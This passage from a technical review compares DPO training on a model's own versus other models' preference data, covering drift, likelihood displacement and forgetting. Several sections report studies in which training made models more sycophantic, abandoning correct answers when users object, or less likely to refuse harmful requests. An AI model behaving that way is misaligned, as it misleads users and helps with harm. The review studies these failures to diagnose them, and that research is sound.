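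The pairs from π_ref include about 20 comparisons of each strong response with the weak one. That gives only a rough estimate of the rewards, but it is enough, because even if DPO learned only half of each strong response's advantage, the policy would give strong responses 67% of the time. If the strong responses were much rarer, a dataset from π_ref would miss them, and the distance to the target would become the problem again.

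On this reading, the two studies are compatible. The data have to include both good responses, which the policy learns to move towards, and responses it currently gives, which it learns to move away from. Song and colleagues' bound similarly contains one density ratio for the target and another for the learned policy. A policy that starts at π_ref and has learned little is still close to π_ref, so data that don't cover π_ref don't cover the learned policy either.

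The example leaves out generalisation, and real results are less extreme. A network trained only on strong responses might learn what makes one better than another and apply that to weaker ones. *InCo-DPO* (2025), for instance, got better results for a Mistral base model with pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than with the model's own responses, but worse results for two instruction-tuned models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred responses is critical. This need not contradict Tang and colleagues, because its analysis pairs high-quality preferred responses with rejected ones from the current policy, as in the last row of the table, whereas both responses in Tang and colleagues' strong pairs came from the strong policy.

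A likely cause of the damage from shuffling is that most shuffled pairs arrive at the wrong time. The rejected responses in an online run are always ones that the policy still gives, but many in shuffled data are ones that it has already abandoned or doesn't yet give. Halving the probability of a response that the policy gives 20% of the time frees a tenth of its output for something better, while doing the same to a response that it gives once in a million frees almost nothing. Tang and colleagues also point out that shuffling moves some poor early responses to the end of training, where they may undo progress. Coverage of the starting policy doesn't explain the damage, since the shuffled dataset includes the early responses too.

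*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests a different cause, that offline losses apply the penalty for leaving π_ref to the wrong responses. Song and colleagues make a similar argument. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* accepts that this contributes but doubts that it explains the whole gap, because adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO doesn't fully close it. It also argues that fresh samples aren't valuable in themselves, since they add no new human judgements. That is correct, but their timing could still help, because training takes a limited number of gradient steps and the pairs used at each step can affect the result even if they contain nothing new.

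Developers can check coverage of π_ref more easily than target distance before training, because coverage doesn't depend on the unknown reward. In the example, the average log probability of the data under π_ref is about −0.1 for pairs from π_ref, −4.6 for pairs from the good policy, and −2.4 for the mixed pairs, even though the mixed pairs are the best of the three. Checking whether at least one response in each pair is likely under π_ref would separate the mixed pairs from the pairs from the good policy.

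## Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy preference data

Since 2025, much of the evidence has come from experiments in which researchers train a model with DPO on its own responses and on other models' responses, then compare the results. They use the source of the responses as a proxy for distance. But another model's responses also differ in quality, length and style. The contrast between the responses in each pair changes too, which affects how reliable the labels are.

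### Swapping the source model

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean became the rejected one. The researchers then repeated the procedure, still training EuroLLM-9B but using responses from a smaller model, aya-3B.

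DPO on the off-policy pairs raised scores on EuroEval, a collection of language-understanding tests, by at most 1.7 points in any language. The largest gain from the model's own responses was 3.6 points, on Italian after training on Italian alone, but this was an outlier. The table shows score changes after training on all seven languages together, with imitation of the highest-scoring responses for comparison.

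| Method and source | Danish | German | English | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, own responses | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| DPO, aya-3B | +1.7 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Imitation, own responses | +1.3 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 | +5.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, aya-3B | −6.3 | −3.4 | −6.0 | −6.4 | −7.5 | −7.4 | −10.3 | −6.8 |

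In this setting, switching to off-policy data lowered scores by about 0.2 points on average for DPO and almost 7 points for imitation. With DPO, the off-policy pairs did better in two languages. Before any training, aya-3B trailed EuroLLM-9B by roughly 7 points on the same tests, so the imitation result probably reflects the weaker teacher.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the origin of the data, not its quality, explains the difference for DPO. Their experiment can't show this, because the foreign source was also the weaker model. They also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7. A low temperature makes sampling less random, so aya-3B's 64 responses were probably similar, which would give its pairs less contrast. A run with a stronger foreign model at the same temperature would have helped separate these explanations.

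### When foreign responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that whether on-policy or off-policy data work better depends on the model. Their off-policy data were the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. For the on-policy data, the model being trained wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled both datasets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and its last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own responses to those in UltraFeedback.

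| Starting model | Before DPO | After DPO on UltraFeedback | After DPO on own responses | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

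Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model first needs diverse data to learn what people prefer. Later it needs high-quality data, which it can generate itself by then. To decide which stage a model is in, they run the comparison in the last column on 2,000 prompts and pick whichever source PairRM ranks higher.

The experiments covered five models, each from three starting points: untrained, after a round on UltraFeedback, and after a round on the model's own responses. PairRM's preference identified the better data source in 14 of these 15 cases. Always choosing the model's own responses, which are the closest data to π_ref, would have been right in only four. The count somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since many differences for the three weakest models are under two points, but the differences for Llama and Zephyr are large.

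Closeness to the starting policy is therefore a poor predictor here, while comparing quality predicts the results well. Target distance could still partly explain them. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so its target policy is far from its own samples and may be closer to UltraFeedback, which includes responses from much stronger models. The researchers estimated neither distance, and they consider KL impractical because they cannot compute the distributions involved.

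Training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct was an attempt to separate the effects of the data's quality and origin. In a first round, these pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own responses and less than half the gain from UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses.

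Llama's responses beat UltraFeedback's preferred ones in 59% of length-controlled comparisons, so absolute quality can't explain the first round. Sun and colleagues attribute it to diversity, but they measured diversity as the difference in log probability between the two responses in a pair, which reflects contrast more than variety. UltraFeedback often pairs models of very different strength, whereas two samples from Llama tend to be similar, and PairRM probably mislabels more of those pairs.

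### Quality of preferred responses and on-policy share

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* comes closer to varying quality and origin separately. The study trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. When the rejected response was always the worst, moving the preferred response from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, moving the rejected response from the worst tier to the second-best lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

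The first of those comparisons also widens the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. A further test therefore kept the preferred responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Narrowing the gap from 3.5 to 1.9 points of reward lowered the win rate by 1.4 points. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised it by between 7 and 9 points.

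The researchers then mixed in pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Preferred responses | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Low quality | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Including a small share of on-policy data helped, especially when the preferred responses were good. Raising the share from 10% to 20% brought no further gain, and the researchers didn't test larger shares because earlier work had found them unstable. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by about two points with the high-quality mixtures. This comparison is the best evidence in this section that the origin of responses matters apart from their quality, because the average score of the preferred responses stayed the same. The quality of the rejected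 responses may have changed, but the earlier tests suggest that this matters less.

According to one theorem in the paper, DPO never changes the probability of a response that is missing from the data. This is too strong, because likelihood displacement can shift probability to such responses.

### Gains from pairs written by weaker models

Open post-training recipes, which publish their data and code, allow tests at a more realistic scale. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes one such recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Models of many sizes and families answer each prompt, and a language model grades the answers and forms the preference pairs. For some prompts, one response comes from the Tülu model and the other from an outside model. The paper calls this "on-policy preference data", but outside models wrote much of it, so the label is a poor guide to how far the data is from the target policy.

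In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) replaced these responses with ones from small models. In their main version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, with no judge. They kept the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the roughly 271,000 prompts.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Trained model's average on 11 benchmarks | Trained model on AlpacaEval 2 |
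|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The preferred responses in the original data were better, with an average GPT-4o grade of 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98 for Qwen 2.5 3B, and they included some responses from the Tülu model. Neither advantage produced a better result. Label noise wasn't much of a problem either. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9.

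A formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps to explain how a model can surpass both of its teachers. Suppose the preferred responses come independently from one distribution π_w and the rejected ones from another, π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The paper argues that the preferred responses limit what DPO can achieve, based on the case where β = 1 and the rejected responses come from π_ref, so the formula reduces to π_w. But at β = 0.1 the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and the policy can go far beyond π_w in whatever direction separates the sources of the preferred and rejected responses.

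Geng and colleagues found that DPO and imitation can move a model in opposite directions on the same data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Imitating the responses with three headings lowered it to 4.4. In a less extreme case with real content, DPO on a dataset from weaker models raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's benchmark average from 63.9 to 64.5, while imitation lowered it to 56.1.

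The true reward r* doesn't appear in the formula. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, training moves towards a policy defined by the contrast between the two models. That policy may not be π*_β, so target distance, the distance from π*_β to the data, may be measured from a policy that training isn't moving towards.

Some preference pairs make a model worse. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always preferring the larger model's response. Results improved with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, the 72B model over the 32B and the 72B over the 14B, left the trained model worse than it was before DPO. In both, the preferred and rejected responses all became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned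 to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own. This resembles the failure that Tang and colleagues found when both responses came from a strong policy.

### Shortcuts in single-pair data

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from the same kind of data. They began with a dataset for OLMo 2, another Allen Institute model, in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judge labeled them. They then regenerated all the responses, using Qwen3-4B for the preferred ones and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. They trained for 1,000 steps with 128 pairs per step.

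The original dataset raised the average score of each of six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The single-pair version made about half of them worse and helped the others little or not at all. On OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was designed for, the original raised the score by 4.80 points, while single-pair versions from several model families lowered it by 0.14 on average. Neither dataset was made for the other six models, so the difference in their results can't come from one version using their own responses and the other using responses from other models.

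Curci and colleagues blame stylistic habits. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p_w of the preferred model's responses and p_l of the rejected model's, a guess based on that feature alone picks the preferred response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_w-p_l|$$

With shares of 60% and 50%, this is 55%, hardly better than chance. DPO can magnify even that small difference. Suppose bullet points are the only difference between the two sources and π_ref uses them half the time. At β = 0.1, the formula for π̂ multiplies the odds of bullet points by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the trained model would use them 98% of the time. Using more source models dilutes such habits if each model sometimes writes the preferred response and sometimes the rejected one. Adding more source models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

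This doesn't fully account for the conflict with Geng and colleagues, whose weak pairs matched the OLMo 2 data on a 7B model (55.0 against 54.8). Some of the later pairings, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, trained a small model on two strong responses, much like the pairings that did harm in the earlier study. Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B is harder to explain this way. The studies also differed in the models trained and the benchmarks used.

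In a related result from *AIR* (2025), DPO worked well when the model's own responses appeared among both the preferred and the rejected responses, and substantially worse when they were all preferred or all rejected. The on-policy share was 50% in every case, so that figure can't be used to tell these datasets apart. The researchers also suspect a shortcut here, since the model can learn to recognise its own writing instead of learning what makes a response good.

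### A side effect in OLMo 3

The recipe for OLMo 3 combines the two approaches. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's preference data contain 125,000 pairs in which a Qwen3-32B response is preferred to a Qwen3-0.6B response, another 125,000 pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 from the responses of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the two main kinds of pair improve different skills and work best together. Its developers found that strong contrast between preferred and rejected responses was essential, and they deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses in the GPT-4.1 pairs. The preferred responses are also often longer, so length varies with quality.

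The resulting model improved on benchmarks but became more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then had the user object in one of eleven ways. OLMo-3-7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase.

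Hardly anything in the dataset resembles this test. Only 4% of the examples are multi-turn, and a search found only 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In none of those does the model wrongly give in. The behaviour apparently came from the contrast between the two Qwen models, since the larger one is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to prefer the 0.6B model's responses, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time. Both runs used the same responses and the same π_ref, so no measure that ignores the labels could have predicted the difference.

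Across 15 pairs of source models, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate fairly well, explaining 76% of the variation. A developer can measure that ratio before training by testing the source models, but only if they know which behaviour to test for.

A second model, Tülu 3, gave similar results. Its official DPO stage, which uses judged response pairs from many models, slightly lowered sycophancy. When the responses to the same prompts came from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B instead, the sycophancy rate more than doubled.

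### Safety training with several sources

Benchmark averages can also hide a loss of safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preference pairs for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o rate the answers. The table shows averages over the six models, and its keyword column counts answers with no standard refusal phrase.

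| Preferred response | Rejected response | Harmful, by GPT-4o's rating | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, highest reward | Model's own, lowest reward | 14% | 54% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Dataset's preferred response | Dataset's rejected response | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 55% | 85% |
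| Dataset's preferred response | Model's own | 57% | 86% |

When the researchers applied the same strategies to 10,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback, each model's average scores on five ordinary benchmarks differed by at most about two points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from data that resemble their own output, but the third and last rows are evidence against this. These rows have the same prompts and preferred responses and differ only in the source of the rejected responses. Replacing the dataset's rejected responses with the model's own brought the data closer to the policy, yet harmful answers rose from 26% to 57%.

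A mismatch between the two responses in each pair fits the results better. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and training loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Models were safest when the two kinds of response were moderately easy to tell apart. The researchers tried to identify the cue the model was using by matching length, cleaning up formatting and matching relevance on one of the datasets, but they didn't find it, and the rate of harmful answers stayed between 49% and 60%, compared with 51% before.

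Wrong labels may be part of the explanation. In the last three rows, the model's own response is always labeled as the rejected one, even when it is a good refusal, so DPO can train the model away from refusing. The other rows use a reward model or human labels. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the pool of eleven models comes second by GPT-4o's rating but first by the keyword count. GPT-4o's rating is probably the better guide because an answer can be harmless without containing a refusal phrase. Still, the advantage of self-generated data is less certain than that of consistent pairing.

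### What changed along with the source

None of these studies reports a density ratio or KL divergence between the target policy and the data. The table groups their results by what happened when the preference data came wholly or partly from other models.

| Outcome | Study and off-policy data | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Wang and colleagues: GPT-4o's responses over the model's own, for safety | Style within pairs, label accuracy |
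| Failed | Geng and colleagues: Qwen 2.5 72B over 32B or 14B | Both responses much stronger than the model |
| Failed | Blank and colleagues: Qwen3-32B over 0.6B, for sycophancy | Sycophancy of the two sources |
| No gain on average | Curci and colleagues: single pairs on OLMo2-1B-SFT | Style, number of sources, no judge |
| Little harm | Zhang and colleagues: aya-3B pairs on EuroLLM-9B | Weaker source, lower temperature |
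| Helped, but less than own data | Sun and colleagues: UltraFeedback on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Quality, contrast within pairs |
| Helped more than own data | Sun and colleagues: UltraFeedback on Zephyr-7B, first round | Quality, contrast within pairs |
| Helped | *What Matters in Data for DPO?*: UltraFeedback on Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Preferred quality held fixed when own responses were added |
| Helped | Geng and colleagues: Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B on Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Lower quality than the Tülu 3 data, no judge |

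The same kind of source appears at both ends of the table, so whether data are off-policy is a weak predictor of training failure. A fairer test of distance would match self-generated responses with responses from other sources on reward score and length, include both kinds among the chosen and rejected responses, and record the average log probability of each dataset under π_ref.

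## What measurements during training predict

During training, a developer can measure realised drift instead of inferring distance from who wrote the data. Drift changes at every step, but target distance is fixed for the whole run, so it can't explain a relation between drift and quality within that run.

### The rise and fall of quality

Rafailov and colleagues measured this relation in 2024, using models that are small by current standards. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization task, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four checkpoints during a single pass through the data and again at the end. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, as described above. Runs with a weak KL penalty often peaked after a quarter of the pass.

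They fitted a curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here R is quality, and a and b are fitted constants. R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. If R is the gain over the reference policy, the gain falls to zero at e times that d, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the data don't single out this formula.

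The curve fits finished runs better than it predicts new ones. Predicting the peak from early in a run requires a precise estimate of a/b, because the peak comes at a KL of 7.4 nats when a/b is 2 and at 11.0 nats when it is 2.2. The curve also differs between models and losses. Under the same constraints, the 1B model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO hardly declined. Gao and colleagues found a different formula for best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses.

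*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* reports the same early peak in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained for two passes on the summarization task and scored by a fixed reward model. At β = 0.01, most offline methods (though not χPO) peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as KL rose.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looked at a later stage, in which already aligned models train on grade-school maths problems. Their safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL from the starting model grew, though larger models lost less. Neither score rose at first, presumably because maths training doesn't aim to improve either quality. Most runs stayed below 0.3 nats per token, but 0.3 nats per token still adds up to 60 nats over a 200-token response.

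### When equal drift gives unequal quality

KL depends on how far a policy has moved but not on whether it moved towards better responses. Suppose π_ref gives one excellent response and one terrible response 1% of the time each. Raising either to 50% gives a KL of 1.6 nats. If a model learns to open every answer with a stock phrase that π_ref uses in 1% of answers, the KL is 4.6 nats, though the answers are no better or worse.

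The clearest real case is the comparison by Tang and colleagues, in which online policies generally beat offline ones at the same KL. Another comes from the importance-sampling experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, where the modified version of DPO at β = 0.1 drifted further than the methods it was compared with and still had the highest win rate.

Some drift is just a change in response length. Rafailov and colleagues regressed DPO's implicit reward on response length and found that length explained more of the reward in smaller models. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the curve of win rate against KL but didn't prevent win rate from declining.

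Offline drift may also be less controlled than online drift. Let ρ be the gap between the log ratios of y_w and y_l in the DPO loss. Near the start of training, when ρ is close to zero, the loss is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho]+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

The second term separates the preferred from the rejected responses, and the third restrains the policy. If the responses come from the current policy, the gradient of the third term is proportional to that of the KL penalty. If they come from π_ref, the two gradients agree only while the policy is close to π_ref. The importance-sampling paper tests this on a problem with four responses. As β became small and the policy moved further from π_ref, the two gradients pointed in increasingly different directions, and eventually in partly opposite ones, so a term that should restrain the policy can push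 it further from π_ref.

Other training statistics are no more reliable. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. For IPO they found a weak relation, but only because larger models had both better training statistics and higher win rates. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies were better than online ones at telling preferred from rejected responses, but wrote worse responses.

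A third common statistic is the margin, the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7B models with DPO at many values of β. For Llama-2-7B, the margin had a correlation of −0.91 with performance on logic problems, so choosing the run with the largest margin would have selected one of the worst reasoners. Training at a high β also did damage that remained after β was lowered. This is a problem for target distance as a predictor, because a high β keeps the target close to π_ref, and a distance calculated from the final β doesn't account for earlier values.

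Even within one model, the same amount of drift can barely affect accuracy on one task and sharply reduce it on another. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about financial filings, using a version of DPO that divides log probabilities by response length and adds a term to keep the preferred responses likely. Averaged over eight runs, accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting details from filings, 3.5 points on writing tool calls and 30 points on sorting queries into five categories. The pairs included no examples of extraction or sorting. Yuan suggests that sorting accuracy fell most because the task's one-label answers look least like the long preferred answers in the data, but three tasks are too few to test this.

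In Yuan's study, the margin was about 7 in the compressed 4-bit format used for training but about 3 on the uncompressed model. A threshold from one setup could therefore be badly wrong in another.

### Likelihood displacement and similar pairs

A fall in the probability of the preferred responses is itself a form of drift. Developers often fine-tune π_ref on the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that in this case

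$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\hat\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The right side is never positive, so the preferred responses should become less likely on average as soon as the policy moves. This is why likelihood displacement can occur while the win rate rises.

Razin and colleagues trace the shift in probability to vectors inside the network. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with one belonging to the token. Suppose the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (1, 0), (1.2, 1) and (−1, 0), where the first number stands for negation and the second for emphasis. If only the hidden embedding can change, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the direction

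$$(1,\,0)-(1.2,\,1)=(-0.2,\,-1)$$

This direction is much less emphatic and slightly less negative. For each unit of movement, the score of "No" falls by 0.2, that of "Never" falls by 1.24, and that of "Yes" rises by 0.2. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. If the model starts at 85% "No", 14% "Yes" and 1% "Never", then after five units it answers "Yes" 55% of the time and "No" 45%. The more similar the two responses in a pair are, the more of the difference between them is unrelated to what makes the preferred one good.

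For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}},\;\sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,\,y_l^{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

Here h is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of the response. A higher score should mean more displacement. Two identical responses score 0, and the score is positive if the rejected response's embeddings sum to twice those of the preferred one. Over 99% of the inner products between embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score high. A length-normalised version corrects for this.

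To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained three models separately on each subset. In all three, the preferred responses gained probability in the low-scoring subsets and lost more probability as the subset's score rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the inner product of the two final embeddings, failed the same test. The results were similar on a second dataset and with IPO in place of DPO.

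Displacement depends on the loss function as well as the preference pairs. In DPO, χPO and related losses, a function f of the density ratio defines the penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) argues that a loss is more prone to displacement when the ratio that minimizes f is further below 1. That ratio is 0.37 for DPO, 0.57 for χPO and 1 for SquaredPO, the paper's own loss. A developer knows these values before training, but they are the same for every dataset.

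### A failure with on-policy pairs

The drop in refusals described near the start of this report occurred when the model was trained on its own responses. For each unsafe prompt, Razin and colleagues had the model write two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a small reward model to rank pairs with the same label. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8%.

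Here μ = π_ref, as in the textbook setting, and the target policy was probably close to π_ref too. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the time on average. For a prompt with that refusal rate, a policy that always refuses, choosing among refusals as π_ref does, has a coverage coefficient of only 1.34. The tie-breaking model's preferences among refusals could put the true target further away, but that target would still refuse. A developer who measured distance would therefore have seen little reason to worry.

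The pairs themselves caused the drop in refusals. In more than 70% of them, both responses were refusals, which resembles training on "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate as before. Keeping just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop, and raised refusals more than adding a supervised term to the loss did. Training on pairs from a varied set of other models, with human labels, caused no displacement. The data further from the target policy were safer in this experiment, but they also had better labels and probably more contrast between responses.

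The result is strong evidence that distance alone is not a sufficient test, but it doesn't contradict the coverage theorems. Those theorems assume an accurate implicit reward. With only one pair of responses per prompt, usually two similar ones, the data gives little information about how refusing compares with complying.

Filtering by CHES has done less well outside safety training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied it to UltraFeedback. Plain DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77 on the paper's two measures of alignment. Keeping 90% of the pairs lowered these scores to 8.13 and 13.91, and keeping half lowered them to 6.16 and 11.93. These results are compatible with the original findings, because CHES predicts displacement, which is often harmless in general instruction-following. Discarding the pairs that cause it can then do more harm than good.

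### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

Fine-tuning can also erase skills that the new data have nothing to do with, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that one quantity predicts how much a model forgets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. They first tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one, so there were many ways to be right. Then they measured the loss of accuracy on clothing.

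A quadratic curve in this forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and supervised and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve. Reverse KL explained 93%, and changes in the network's weights or activations explained 34% to 58%. For Qwen 2.5 3B, trained on maths, science questions or tool use, the forward KL explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also manipulated the drift directly. They constructed labels that were always correct but as close as possible to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had otherwise caused the least. This is good evidence that, in the small network, how far the final policy had moved from the original mattered more than the algorithm.

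The quantity in this formula compares the trained model with its starting point. Unlike target distance, it includes neither the true reward nor the source of the data. But target distance sets a minimum for drift. If π₀ answers correctly with probability p, the closest policy that is always correct keeps the correct responses in their original proportions, and its reverse KL from π₀ is −log p. This minimum is 0.7 nats at p = 50% and 4.6 nats at p = 1%. A developer can estimate p before training. The same policy is also the limit of π*_β as β approaches zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the closest correct policy that the model can represent.

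Other methods can end much further from the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared three ways of training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on instruction-following (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The table gives the forward KL from the starting model, followed by the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in points.

| Training method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
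|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the model's own correct responses | 52.4; 6.9 | 39.3; 34.6 | 796.7; 25.3 |
| Imitating a 70B model's responses | 61.1; 26.2 | 48.4; 28.9 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |
| GRPO | 2.6; 1.6 | 4.1; 0.3 | 70.6; −0.6 |

GRPO drifted least and forgot least on every task, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. Among the imitation runs, however, KL predicted forgetting poorly. On MMLU, the run with the smaller KL forgot more. GRPO on Countdown drifted further than any imitation run on the other two tasks but forgot nothing, though longer responses may account for part of the larger KL. Across all runs, including those with a second model, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so KL accounted for 27% of the variation in forgetting.

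The first row of the table also shows a second failure with on-policy data, because training on the starting model's own responses did not keep the model close to it. Raising a success rate from 20% to 99% by reweighting takes a forward KL of only 3.2 nats, but the model moved more than ten times as far on MMLU.

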